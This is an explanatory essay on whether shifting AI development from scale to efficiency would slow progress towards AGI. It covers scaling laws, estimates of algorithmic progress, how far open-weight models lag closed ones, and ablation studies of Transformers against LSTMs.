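# Efficiency, scaling and the case for investing in general AI

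## What the dispute is about

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by fitting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to a very large body of writing. They run chatbots, as well as agents that carry out long tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision. Developers have made these models more capable mainly by training them with more computing power, but they have also kept finding methods that get the same result with less. People disagree about whether progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do most human cognitive work, would slow if developers shifted some of their effort from size to efficiency. They also disagree about whether current investment in AGI would still make sense after such a shift.

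Commentators took this up in early 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek built a strong model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. The argument resumed in 2026, when leading developers began to cut their prices.

### Training, inference and compute

In training, a model reads text and predicts, at each position, the next token, which is a short word or part of one. A formula called the loss measures how far the prediction was from the actual next token. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the prediction the forward pass and the correction the backward pass. Inference uses only the forward pass, with the finished model predicting one token after another to produce its answer.

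Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training or inference takes, or the hardware that supplies them. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token and the backward pass takes about twice as many. Training therefore takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 operations. Answering a user then takes about 140 billion operations for each token the model reads or writes. The developer pays for training once and for inference as long as anyone uses the model.

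### What a scaling law predicts

The case for buying more compute rests on a regularity that Kaplan and colleagues measured at OpenAI. They trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Provided that the model had the right size for the budget and enough data, the loss L fell as a power of the compute C:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. With ten times the compute, the loss comes out at 10^−0.05, or 0.89, of what it was, a cut of about 11 per cent. The next cut of 11 per cent costs ten times as much again. Equal steps in performance need multiplied resources, and halving the loss at this exponent would take 2^20, roughly a million, times the compute.

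*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives a slightly more favourable estimate, with a typical exponent between 0.05 and 0.10. At 0.10, a halving takes 1,024 times the resources, which the paper still calls unsustainable. It also distinguishes diminishing returns from the "wall" that sceptics often speak of, which in its terms would be a negative exponent, where more data makes the model worse.

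Part of this pessimism comes from the formula. Even a perfect model could not predict every next word correctly, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the law with a floor below which the loss cannot fall. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that fits without the floor badly underestimate the exponent. If the loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.5, a fall of 0.2 is a tenth of the total loss but 40 per cent of the loss that training could remove.

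Users pay for a model that finishes the job, not for a lower loss. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares the time horizon of OpenAI's models with the company's research compute from 2018 to 2025 and finds that both grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate. Better methods account for some of the growth in time horizon, so the match does not show how much compute contributed. Still, a large change in what models can do can evidently accompany a loss curve that looks almost flat.

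These laws describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. "Scaling" now also refers to two other things that developers have scaled up since late 2024: reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a grader scores the attempts, and the compute a model uses at inference to work through a problem before it answers.

### What an efficiency gain is

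An efficiency gain is a change of method that lets a model reach a given level of performance with less compute. The usual example is Chinchilla. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated that the best use of an earlier model's training budget, Gopher's, was to train a model four times smaller on four times as much text. The researchers built that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. It also needs only about a quarter as much compute as Gopher for each token at inference, by the rule of two operations per parameter.

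Researchers measure such a gain by how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) notes that most improvements have the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale. Fewer improve the scaling exponent, and their gain grows with the size of the training run.

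In an early 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett gave a best estimate, with great uncertainty, that the pre-training compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a result that takes 900 units of compute today would take 100 in two years. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques among these gains, as well as mathematical improvements.

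### Three meanings of "a shift to efficiency"

The phrase can mean that developers use as much compute as before, but with better methods. Chinchilla fits this description, since it was trained with the same amount of compute as Gopher.

It can also mean that compute grows more slowly, whether developers choose this or run short of money, chips or electricity. Whitfill and colleagues worked through one such case, based on OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028.

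Developers may instead change their goal from a stronger model to a cheaper one. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reported in September that AI companies were turning their attention to cost after years of competing to have the best model. The price lists fit that account. OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent on 30 July, from $1 to 20 cents per million input tokens (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). But a price cut is weak evidence of an efficiency gain, because a company can also fund it by accepting a lower margin. Woolf reads OpenAI's own chart as showing that Luna would have lost to a DeepSeek model at the old price.

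Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one of these as evidence for another. A better method that researchers found using a huge cluster of chips is weak evidence of what they would find if the cluster stopped growing. And a company that cuts the price of its small model may be training its largest one at the same time.

### Three questions

Participants in the debate also conflate three questions: whether work on efficiency slows the growth of capability or sustains it, whether investment on the scale needed to pursue AGI will pay for itself, and whether models are already good enough for most of what people do with them.

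Cheaper models can be good enough for most work while the leading models are still worth paying for, as traffic on OpenRouter shows. OpenRouter, which covers only part of the market, is a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which mostly cost less, handled 78 per cent of its tokens in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter that week. The leading models have also kept improving. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, from 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini to 166 for its GPT-6 Astra two years later.

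The questions affect one another. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the corporate spending platform Ramp showing that frontier models' share of American business usage fell from about 53 per cent in early August 2026 to 45 per cent by September. Ramp's chief economist called this a "crack in the AI thesis", referring to the idea that cheaper tokens would greatly increase demand for the best models. If that demand doesn't appear, investors may stop paying for larger training runs well before the runs stop producing better models.

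### What people mean by AGI

The question about investment is hard to define partly because the participants mean different things by AGI. Barnett defines it as technology that can substitute for human workers in all labour tasks, physical as well as digital, and cites analyses in which it raises economic growth above 30 per cent a year. He also thinks that AI able to automate only remote work, which falls well short of that definition, would probably more than double GDP, so on his view investors could earn very high returns even if AGI is never built.

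METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines AGI as having an "infinite" time horizon, meaning that it can complete tasks that take people arbitrarily long. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so the steady trend in time horizons cannot by itself give a date for AGI in this sense. It can only give dates for earlier milestones, such as completing tasks that take a person a month.

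Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, thinks the term "AGI" sets too high a standard. He said that a human being "is not an AGI" because a person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead (quoted in *Bluesky Thread*, 2025). Someone who shares that view would value a system that learns well on the job over one that already knows everything when its training ends.

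### The main positions

Barnett argues that efficiency encourages scaling because better methods raise what developers can expect from large training runs, and because cheaper AI is used in place of people for more work. He points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while better methods were cutting the cost of training.

Whitfill and colleagues expect progress to slow as compute growth slows. In their model, if compute grows at half the rate, so does the time horizon. Better methods do not make up the difference, because the model assumes that finding them takes experiments, which require compute. This assumption rules out AI systems improving their own software fast enough to compensate for scarce chips.

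Sutskever argues that new ideas now matter more than scale. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he dated the "age of scaling" to 2020–2025 and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

Chris Selland, who tracks the use of AI models, suspects that the market needs cheaper models more than stronger ones. He draws on Clayton Christensen's theory of overshooting, in which market leaders eventually supply more performance than ordinary customers can use.

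Some of these views are closer than they sound. Barnett would agree with Whitfill and colleagues that compute has driven much of the progress so far, but he asks how efficiency affects spending, while they ask what happens when spending falters. Sutskever calls the new period the age of research again, "just with big computers". He later clarified, as The Decoder (2025) reported, that scaling will keep bringing improvements but "something important" will still be missing. His position is closer to using the same compute with better methods than to using less compute.

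Barnett and Selland are harder to reconcile. Their disagreement depends on whether AI is already close to a finished product, a condition Barnett identifies. If it is, he concedes, efficiency mostly makes existing chatbots cheaper, the market saturates and spending on compute falls. He compares this to mobile phones, where a second one adds little for a person who can only use one at a time. If instead the next models can take over whole jobs, people use far more AI as it gets cheaper, and spending rises.

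In *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (2026), Selland found that about 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3 per cent to models at $5 or more. He nevertheless called overshooting "still an open question", because these figures show what capability buyers chose, not what their work required. Companies may overpay out of habit. He gives only one example of a job measured against its needs, his own model for forecasting the football World Cup. It turned out not to need a frontier model, as the Christensen Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?* describes. A proper test, he suggests, would take real business tasks, set the standard of success in advance, and run each task on the whole range of models to find the cheapest one that passes.

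## How an efficiency gain becomes a stronger model or a cheaper one

Barnett's case for more spending and Selland's suspicion that the market wants cheaper models both start with someone finding a method that needs less compute. A developer with that method can keep its training budget and build a stronger model, or cut the budget and build the same model. The choice depends partly on the developer's resources and partly on the method, since some methods help much more with one option than the other.

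### Effective compute

If a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of three, a training run of 10^25 operations does the work of 3 × 10^25 operations with the old method. Researchers call the larger figure effective compute:

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × physical training compute

The efficiency gain here includes every improvement since some reference date. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's February 2026 guide for Epoch AI, illustrates the gain with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method moves the whole line to the left. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the compute saved at a given capability, and the vertical distance is the capability gained at a given compute budget.

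The graph assumes that the two lines are parallel, but they are not when gains are scale-dependent, meaning that they grow with the size of the training run. Effective compute also depends on a comparison that nobody can make directly, because nobody in 2012 trained a model with today's budgets. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) explains that researchers usually train small models with the old method and extrapolate.

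### The access effect and the performance effect

The names for the two uses of a gain come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to methods that need less data. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, carried them over to compute. They write the performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars as

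p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and methods get better, so both functions rise over time. The access effect is the fall in the investment needed for a fixed performance. The performance effect is the rise in performance from a fixed investment. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips account for part of that fall, so it overstates the gain from methods alone.

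An efficiency gain that everyone can use leads to both stronger models and cheaper ones. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller one and an individual, each with a constant budget, and a capability that none of them can yet afford. As efficiency improves, the large company can afford it first, then the smaller one, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has moved on to something better, so on this account it keeps its lead even as cheap AI spreads.

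The lead does shrink if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better method now barely helps the leader but still helps everyone else. The lead grows if the leader raises its budget faster than others do, or keeps its methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

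### What the main techniques do

Better architectures and training methods mostly have a strong performance effect, because a company can apply them to its largest training run. The best-known recent example is mixture-of-experts, which divides much of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses a routing component to send each token to only a few of them. The model can then have very many parameters but use only a small share of them on each token, which cuts the cost of training and inference.

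DeepSeek refined this design in its V3 model. It added shared experts, which process every token, and a new way of spreading the work evenly among the others. It also changed the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. In his essay for Epoch AI, Barnett expects these changes to improve performance even in training runs larger than any so far. DeepSeek used them to match existing models with far less compute, but richer rivals could use the same techniques to get better performance.

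Distillation, by contrast, mostly has an access effect. The developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. As Ho points out, a company whose largest run so far used 10^25 operations cannot use distillation to get past what that run achieved. The distinction is less clear for the most capable models, since Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

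Quantisation means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it fits on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality. Quantising a model after training lets more people use it but does not make the most advanced models more capable. Low-precision arithmetic during training can lead to a stronger model, because it lets a developer do a larger training run on the same budget. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that chips built for it deliver up to ten times as many operations per dollar. The formula for effective compute already counts this gain as more physical compute, so it should not be counted again as a better method.

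Much of the measured gain may come from better training data rather than from these techniques. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data is mainly what developers have improved. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3, but nobody tests for that. On this view, part of the gain comes from no longer using compute on things users don't care about. Ho finds the argument plausible, partly because models improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast gains, so Ho doubts that data explains the whole gain.

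### How fast training becomes more efficient

Barnett's factor of three a year is the usual historical figure. It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study that fitted a statistical model to language models released between 2012 and 2023 and covered only pre-training. With updated data, the 95 per cent interval runs from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 64 a year. The study also concluded that larger training runs had mattered more than better methods over the decade.

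Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the fact that most benchmarks last only a year or two before models master them. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Within each family of Meta's Llama models, models of different sizes share the same methods and data, so comparing them separates k from b. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year's improvement, a developer using the old methods would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

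The result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only four models in each family. Using the k from Llama 2 gives an efficiency gain of four times a year, while using the k from Llama 3.1 gives twenty. The less compute appears to improve models, the more of the progress the calculation attributes to better methods. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all the models at once, the gain was only 2.7 times a year. That figure is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, which makes compute look more useful than it is.

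Scher measured a slightly different quantity, the yearly fall in the smallest amount of compute used to reach each level of capability, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. He calls this catch-up progress, as distinct from frontier progress, and expects it to be faster in some respects because followers can distil from leaders and already know that the goal is reachable. Catch-up progress corresponds closely to the access effect.

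A critic replying to Scher objected that the method seemed unreliable, since its results for individual levels ranged from a factor of about 2 to about 30,000 a year. The range is so wide partly because a single inefficient model can distort the trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute, which a naive calculation converts to an annual gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times. Dropping two suspect models from Scher's data cut the weighted average to 44 times a year but left the median at 16. The critic still thought the method overestimated progress, since newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks and often use more compute at inference, but also thought that three times a year was too low for catch-up.

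| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Frontier models, mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× across model families |
| Ho and colleagues, k from all models | Frontier models, mostly pre-training | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× (95% interval) |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, including post-training | 16× | about 2–30,000× across capability levels |
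| Scher, overall judgement | Catch-up over the following year | 20× | 2–200× (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's judgement, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) |

"Several times a year" is about as precise as this evidence allows. I would not read the rise from 3 in the oldest estimate to 10 or 20 in the newer ones as an acceleration, because the newer estimates also count post-training or measure catch-up.

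### If compute stopped growing

Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2010, or about quadrupled each year. If efficiency also triples in a year, effective compute grows twelvefold. If physical compute stops growing but efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, effective compute grows threefold a year.

Capability on scales such as Ho and colleagues' rises with the logarithm of compute, so equal multiples of compute add equal amounts of capability. If effective compute grew threefold a year instead of twelvefold, capability would therefore rise at about 44 per cent of the former pace (ln 3 / ln 12), rather than a quarter. A tenfold increase in effective compute would take about 25 months instead of 11.

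The share of progress that would continue if compute stopped growing depends heavily on the rate of efficiency gains, which is uncertain. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, a twofold annual efficiency gain would preserve a third of the former pace, a tenfold gain 62 per cent, and a fiftyfold gain 74 per cent. The result is similar on Ho and colleagues' own scale, where frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. They estimate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5.

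All these figures assume that researchers would keep finding better methods at the same rate without larger training runs. The next section tests that assumption.

### How far behind the followers are

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is a rough measure of how quickly capabilities spread. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an August 2026 analysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each. It then measures how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. In the current era of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

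Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. But the fall across their last two eras was only 29 to 44 per cent, and three eras make a short trend. The lag on Epoch AI's index has not narrowed steadily either. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months from January 2026, a slight widening that *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June.

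The AI company Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) drew a line through the past lags between open-weight models and the closed frontier, and the line reached zero on that date. On that day, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

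The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay in cybersecurity than Epoch AI had found for general capability. Benchmark scores may understate the lag. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their own tests. Release dates can also understate it, because developers may hold finished closed models for months before releasing them. GPT-4, for example, completed training 218 days before its release.

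Efficiency gains alone would not let a small developer stay within a few months of the leaders. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a follower four months behind still needs almost half of what the leader used. It would take three years for the compute needed to fall to a thousandth, or more than six if it fell threefold a year. Companies that follow within months must therefore have large budgets or save compute by distilling from the leaders' models. Everyone else gets access to these capabilities because those companies publish their models' parameters.

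### Whether cheap and expensive models converge

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that in the long run even a developer with a small, fixed budget will come close to the frontier. The paper compares a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on training every year with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Each year, both developers get 1.4 times as many operations per dollar from cheaper chips and a further 2.8-fold gain from better methods.

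The loss of each model follows a scaling law with a floor:

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

where C is effective compute. The floor is the same for both developers, so it drops out when one loss is subtracted from the other. What remains is the difference between two shrinking quantities. The leader's reducible loss shrinks faster, which opens a gap, but once it has little left to remove, the meek model starts to close in.

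With these values, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to about 0.09 by year ten and 0.01 by year twenty. By year ten, the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as its meek rival.

The evidence for this is thin, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, models in a fixed price range had moved closer to the best models. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. Timing may explain some of this second result. The time to the gap's predicted peak runs from when a given budget last produced a leading model. For models with 7 billion parameters, that was around 2023, which puts the peak around 2027.

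A more serious objection came from the same research group a year later. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The time horizon has no upper limit and appears to grow much faster than that.

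Suppose a task consists of many independent steps and a model gets each one wrong 1 per cent of the time. The model has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps without an error. Halving the error rate raises its success on a single step only from 99 to 99.5 per cent, but gives it an even chance of finishing about 138 steps. Someone who checks the work after every step will hardly notice the difference, but someone who wants to hand over a whole project can hand over one twice as long. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute.

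Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by about 4.4 months on the time horizon, which means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If that ratio holds, an open model can handle tasks of about 7 hours when a closed one can handle 12, and 69 hours when a closed one can handle 120. The difference in hours would then grow tenfold even though the delay stayed the same.

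The convergence argument also depends on better methods reaching everyone. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may gain a lasting advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, which a company without those users cannot copy. Fogelson and colleagues reply that convergence still follows in the long run as long as some progress is shared, though it could take much longer, which does little to help a small developer that needs customers now.

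Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data. They treat language models as approaching a fixed target, the distribution of human text, and a system that learns from its own attempts has no such target. They also make an exception for competition, where a small edge can decide who wins. Pilz and colleagues give trading and lawsuits as examples, where a slightly better model may be worth much more than its rival.

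For an investor, the value of a lead depends on what customers are buying. Any budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a player who only wants an opponent that can beat them has no reason to pay for a stronger program. A company that wants to delegate ever longer projects has reason to pay for a stronger model, and Fogelson and colleagues expect spending on compute to produce a durable advantage in such markets.

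## Whether better methods can be found without larger training runs

The estimate that capability would rise at 44 per cent of its former pace if compute stopped growing assumes that researchers would keep finding better methods just as fast. They might not, because some methods improve results only in large training runs and because testing any idea takes compute.

The most detailed evidence on the first point comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), written by an MIT group led by Gundlach, who was also first author of the paper on "meek" models. The group tried to explain the efficiency gain found in Epoch AI's 2024 study of pre-training, which was nearly threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. If a steady stream of inventions produced that gain, removing them from a modern model should make it thousands of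 times less efficient.

### Removing the improvements one by one

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, an architecture from 2017. Many earlier ones were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. A Transformer instead uses attention and processes all the tokens at once.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers with up-to-date components, replaced components with older versions, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss, a method called ablation. Most of the differences were small, and no single change gave a fourfold gain. A modern optimiser, the rule by which training adjusts the parameters, was 1.67 times as efficient as the older one. Rescaling the network's internal values before the attention step was 1.87 times as efficient as rescaling them after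 it. Three schedules for changing the size of the adjustments during training were within 5 per cent of one another in efficiency.

The gains also overlap. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that the changes between an early Transformer and a modern one would give a 3.5-fold gain if their separate gains multiplied, but together they gave about 1.3-fold.

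The whole modern Transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as an LSTM. For improvements they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies: about twofold for mixture-of-experts, threefold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These four factors multiply to about 60, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

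These results come from a very small scale, around 10^15 operations. To see whether the gains change with size, Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures at eight sizes, up to 11 million parameters for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer, and fitted a scaling law to each. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew.

A small difference in the exponent is enough to produce a very large gain. Suppose the loss above the floor is a × C^−α for the old method and b × C^−β for the new one. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs some larger amount C′, and setting the two losses equal gives

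C′ / C = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain. If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is 1.4 times the old one, the gain grows as C^0.4, or 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. That is roughly the growth between the two points that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The remaining rows of the table extend the fitted lines well beyond the experiments.

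| Training compute | Gain from LSTM to Transformer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 10^15 operations | 6.3× | Measured |
| About 3 × 10^16 | 26× | Measured |
| Large runs of 2017 | 91× | Extrapolated |
| 1.3 × 10^22 (2023) | 725×, later revised to 352× | Extrapolated |
| About 10^23 (2025) | 846× before the revision | Extrapolated |

The last two rows describe an older style of Transformer, so they leave out the benefit of later improvements. The years come from a trend line through many notable models, and the largest runs were far bigger. For instance, Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations.

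Another part of the missing gain came from correcting a mistake by Kaplan and colleagues, who had advised developers to put most of any increase in compute into a larger model. With ten times the compute, their rule gives about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. The Chinchilla researchers found that parameters and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each in this case.

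Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of this mistake without running an experiment. They took the law that the Chinchilla researchers had fitted,

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and put in the values that Kaplan's rule recommends for each budget. They then worked out how much compute would reach the same loss with the better split. Their formula gives a saving of about 1.2-fold at 10^20 operations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7-fold at 10^23. The saving grows because Kaplan's rule leaves larger and larger models short of text.

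In the version listed for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for 6,930-fold of the 22,000-fold gain. Their November 2026 revision lowers this to about 3,360-fold, the product of 352 from the change of architecture, 3.7 from the Chinchilla correction and about 2.6 from everything else. Because these factors multiply, their shares have to be compared in logarithms. Measured that way, the first two, which depend on scale, still make up about 88 per cent of the explained gain. Better data or many small inventions might account for the remaining factor of 6.5.

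Measured efficiency can keep rising even when nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, on a budget that grows at the historical rate. The model's efficiency gain over an LSTM rises by 63 per cent a year, while its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold.

### Progress at fixed compute

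In the version of the paper that Forethought used, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, doubling about every 7 months. If every training run had been held at 10^18 operations, the same inventions would have raised efficiency only 155-fold. It would have doubled about every 13 months, a 1.9-fold gain per year.

In the earlier example, effective compute grew twelvefold a year, and methods kept improving threefold a year after compute stopped growing. If methods improve only 1.9-fold a year instead, capability rises at 26 per cent of its former pace (ln 1.9 / ln 12) rather than 44 per cent. A tenfold increase in effective compute would then take about 43 months rather than 25.

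The 26 per cent figure shows how sensitive the earlier result was, but it is a poor forecast. A budget of 10^18 operations is tens of millions of times smaller than recent large runs, and nobody proposes freezing compute at that level. The 155-fold gain also came almost entirely from replacing the LSTM, which can only happen once. Without another change of that size, progress at fixed compute would be much slower than the 13-month doubling time suggests.

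The inputs are also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress at 10^18 operations was only 20-fold over about ten years, less than the 32-fold they attribute to better hardware over a decade. A 20-fold gain works out at 1.35-fold a year, which would preserve only 12 per cent of the former pace. Forethought was also writing before the November revision halved the Transformer's estimated advantage.

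The drop after a freeze would also look smaller if progress were measured against current models. The threefold yearly gain in the example includes the Transformer's growing advantage over architectures that no leading developer would use today. Against current models, methods were improving more slowly than that even while compute was growing.

The experiments themselves are also open to doubt. In Epoch AI's guide to software progress, Ho calls it heroic to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude and notes that scale-dependence might change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues concede that they could have tuned their LSTMs better. Researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and hardly anyone has made the same effort for LSTMs. Better tuning might narrow the gap between the two or even change how it varies with scale.

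### Whether the big ideas needed big computers

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a study at the University of Chicago, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It sorted seven well-known advances by whether they help at every scale or mainly at large ones, and estimated the gain from each using published results. The large-scale group included the Transformer (20- to 50-fold), mixture-of-experts (7- to 11-fold) and sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones (about 5- to 7-fold). The methods that help at every scale had gains of about 1.7-fold at most, though one of them, FlashAttention, also makes attention run two to four times as fast on the same chips without reducing the number of operations.

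They then trained two small models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, to test some of these methods. A value below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Group | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Large-scale | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Large-scale | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation | Every scale | 1.84× | 1.42× |
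| Rotary position embeddings | Every scale | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | Every scale | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues take the first two rows as support for their classification, since both methods hurt the smaller model and barely hurt the larger one. This support is weak because neither method showed a gain above 1 at either size, and the reported losses are inconsistent with the reported gains. In the larger model, both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the study's own definition.

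The last three rows do not fit the classification well, because methods that are supposed to help equally at every scale lost much of their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and all the runs stopped after 50,000 steps, whereas a full run of the larger model takes about 600,000. But if such gains do shrink with scale, small experiments would overstate how much these methods would help a frontier model.

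Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, wrote that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that they accounted for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version called the claim about compute false. The Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all came from papers whose final runs used only about 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of a frontier run.

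The compute figures that Sanderson and colleagues give for the Transformer support the commenter. At English-to-German translation, the original base model, which took 3.3 × 10^18 operations to train, beat a combination of rival models that took 7.7 × 10^19, more than twenty times as many. This advantage was visible without a giant computer. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found the Transformer ahead at 10^15 operations.

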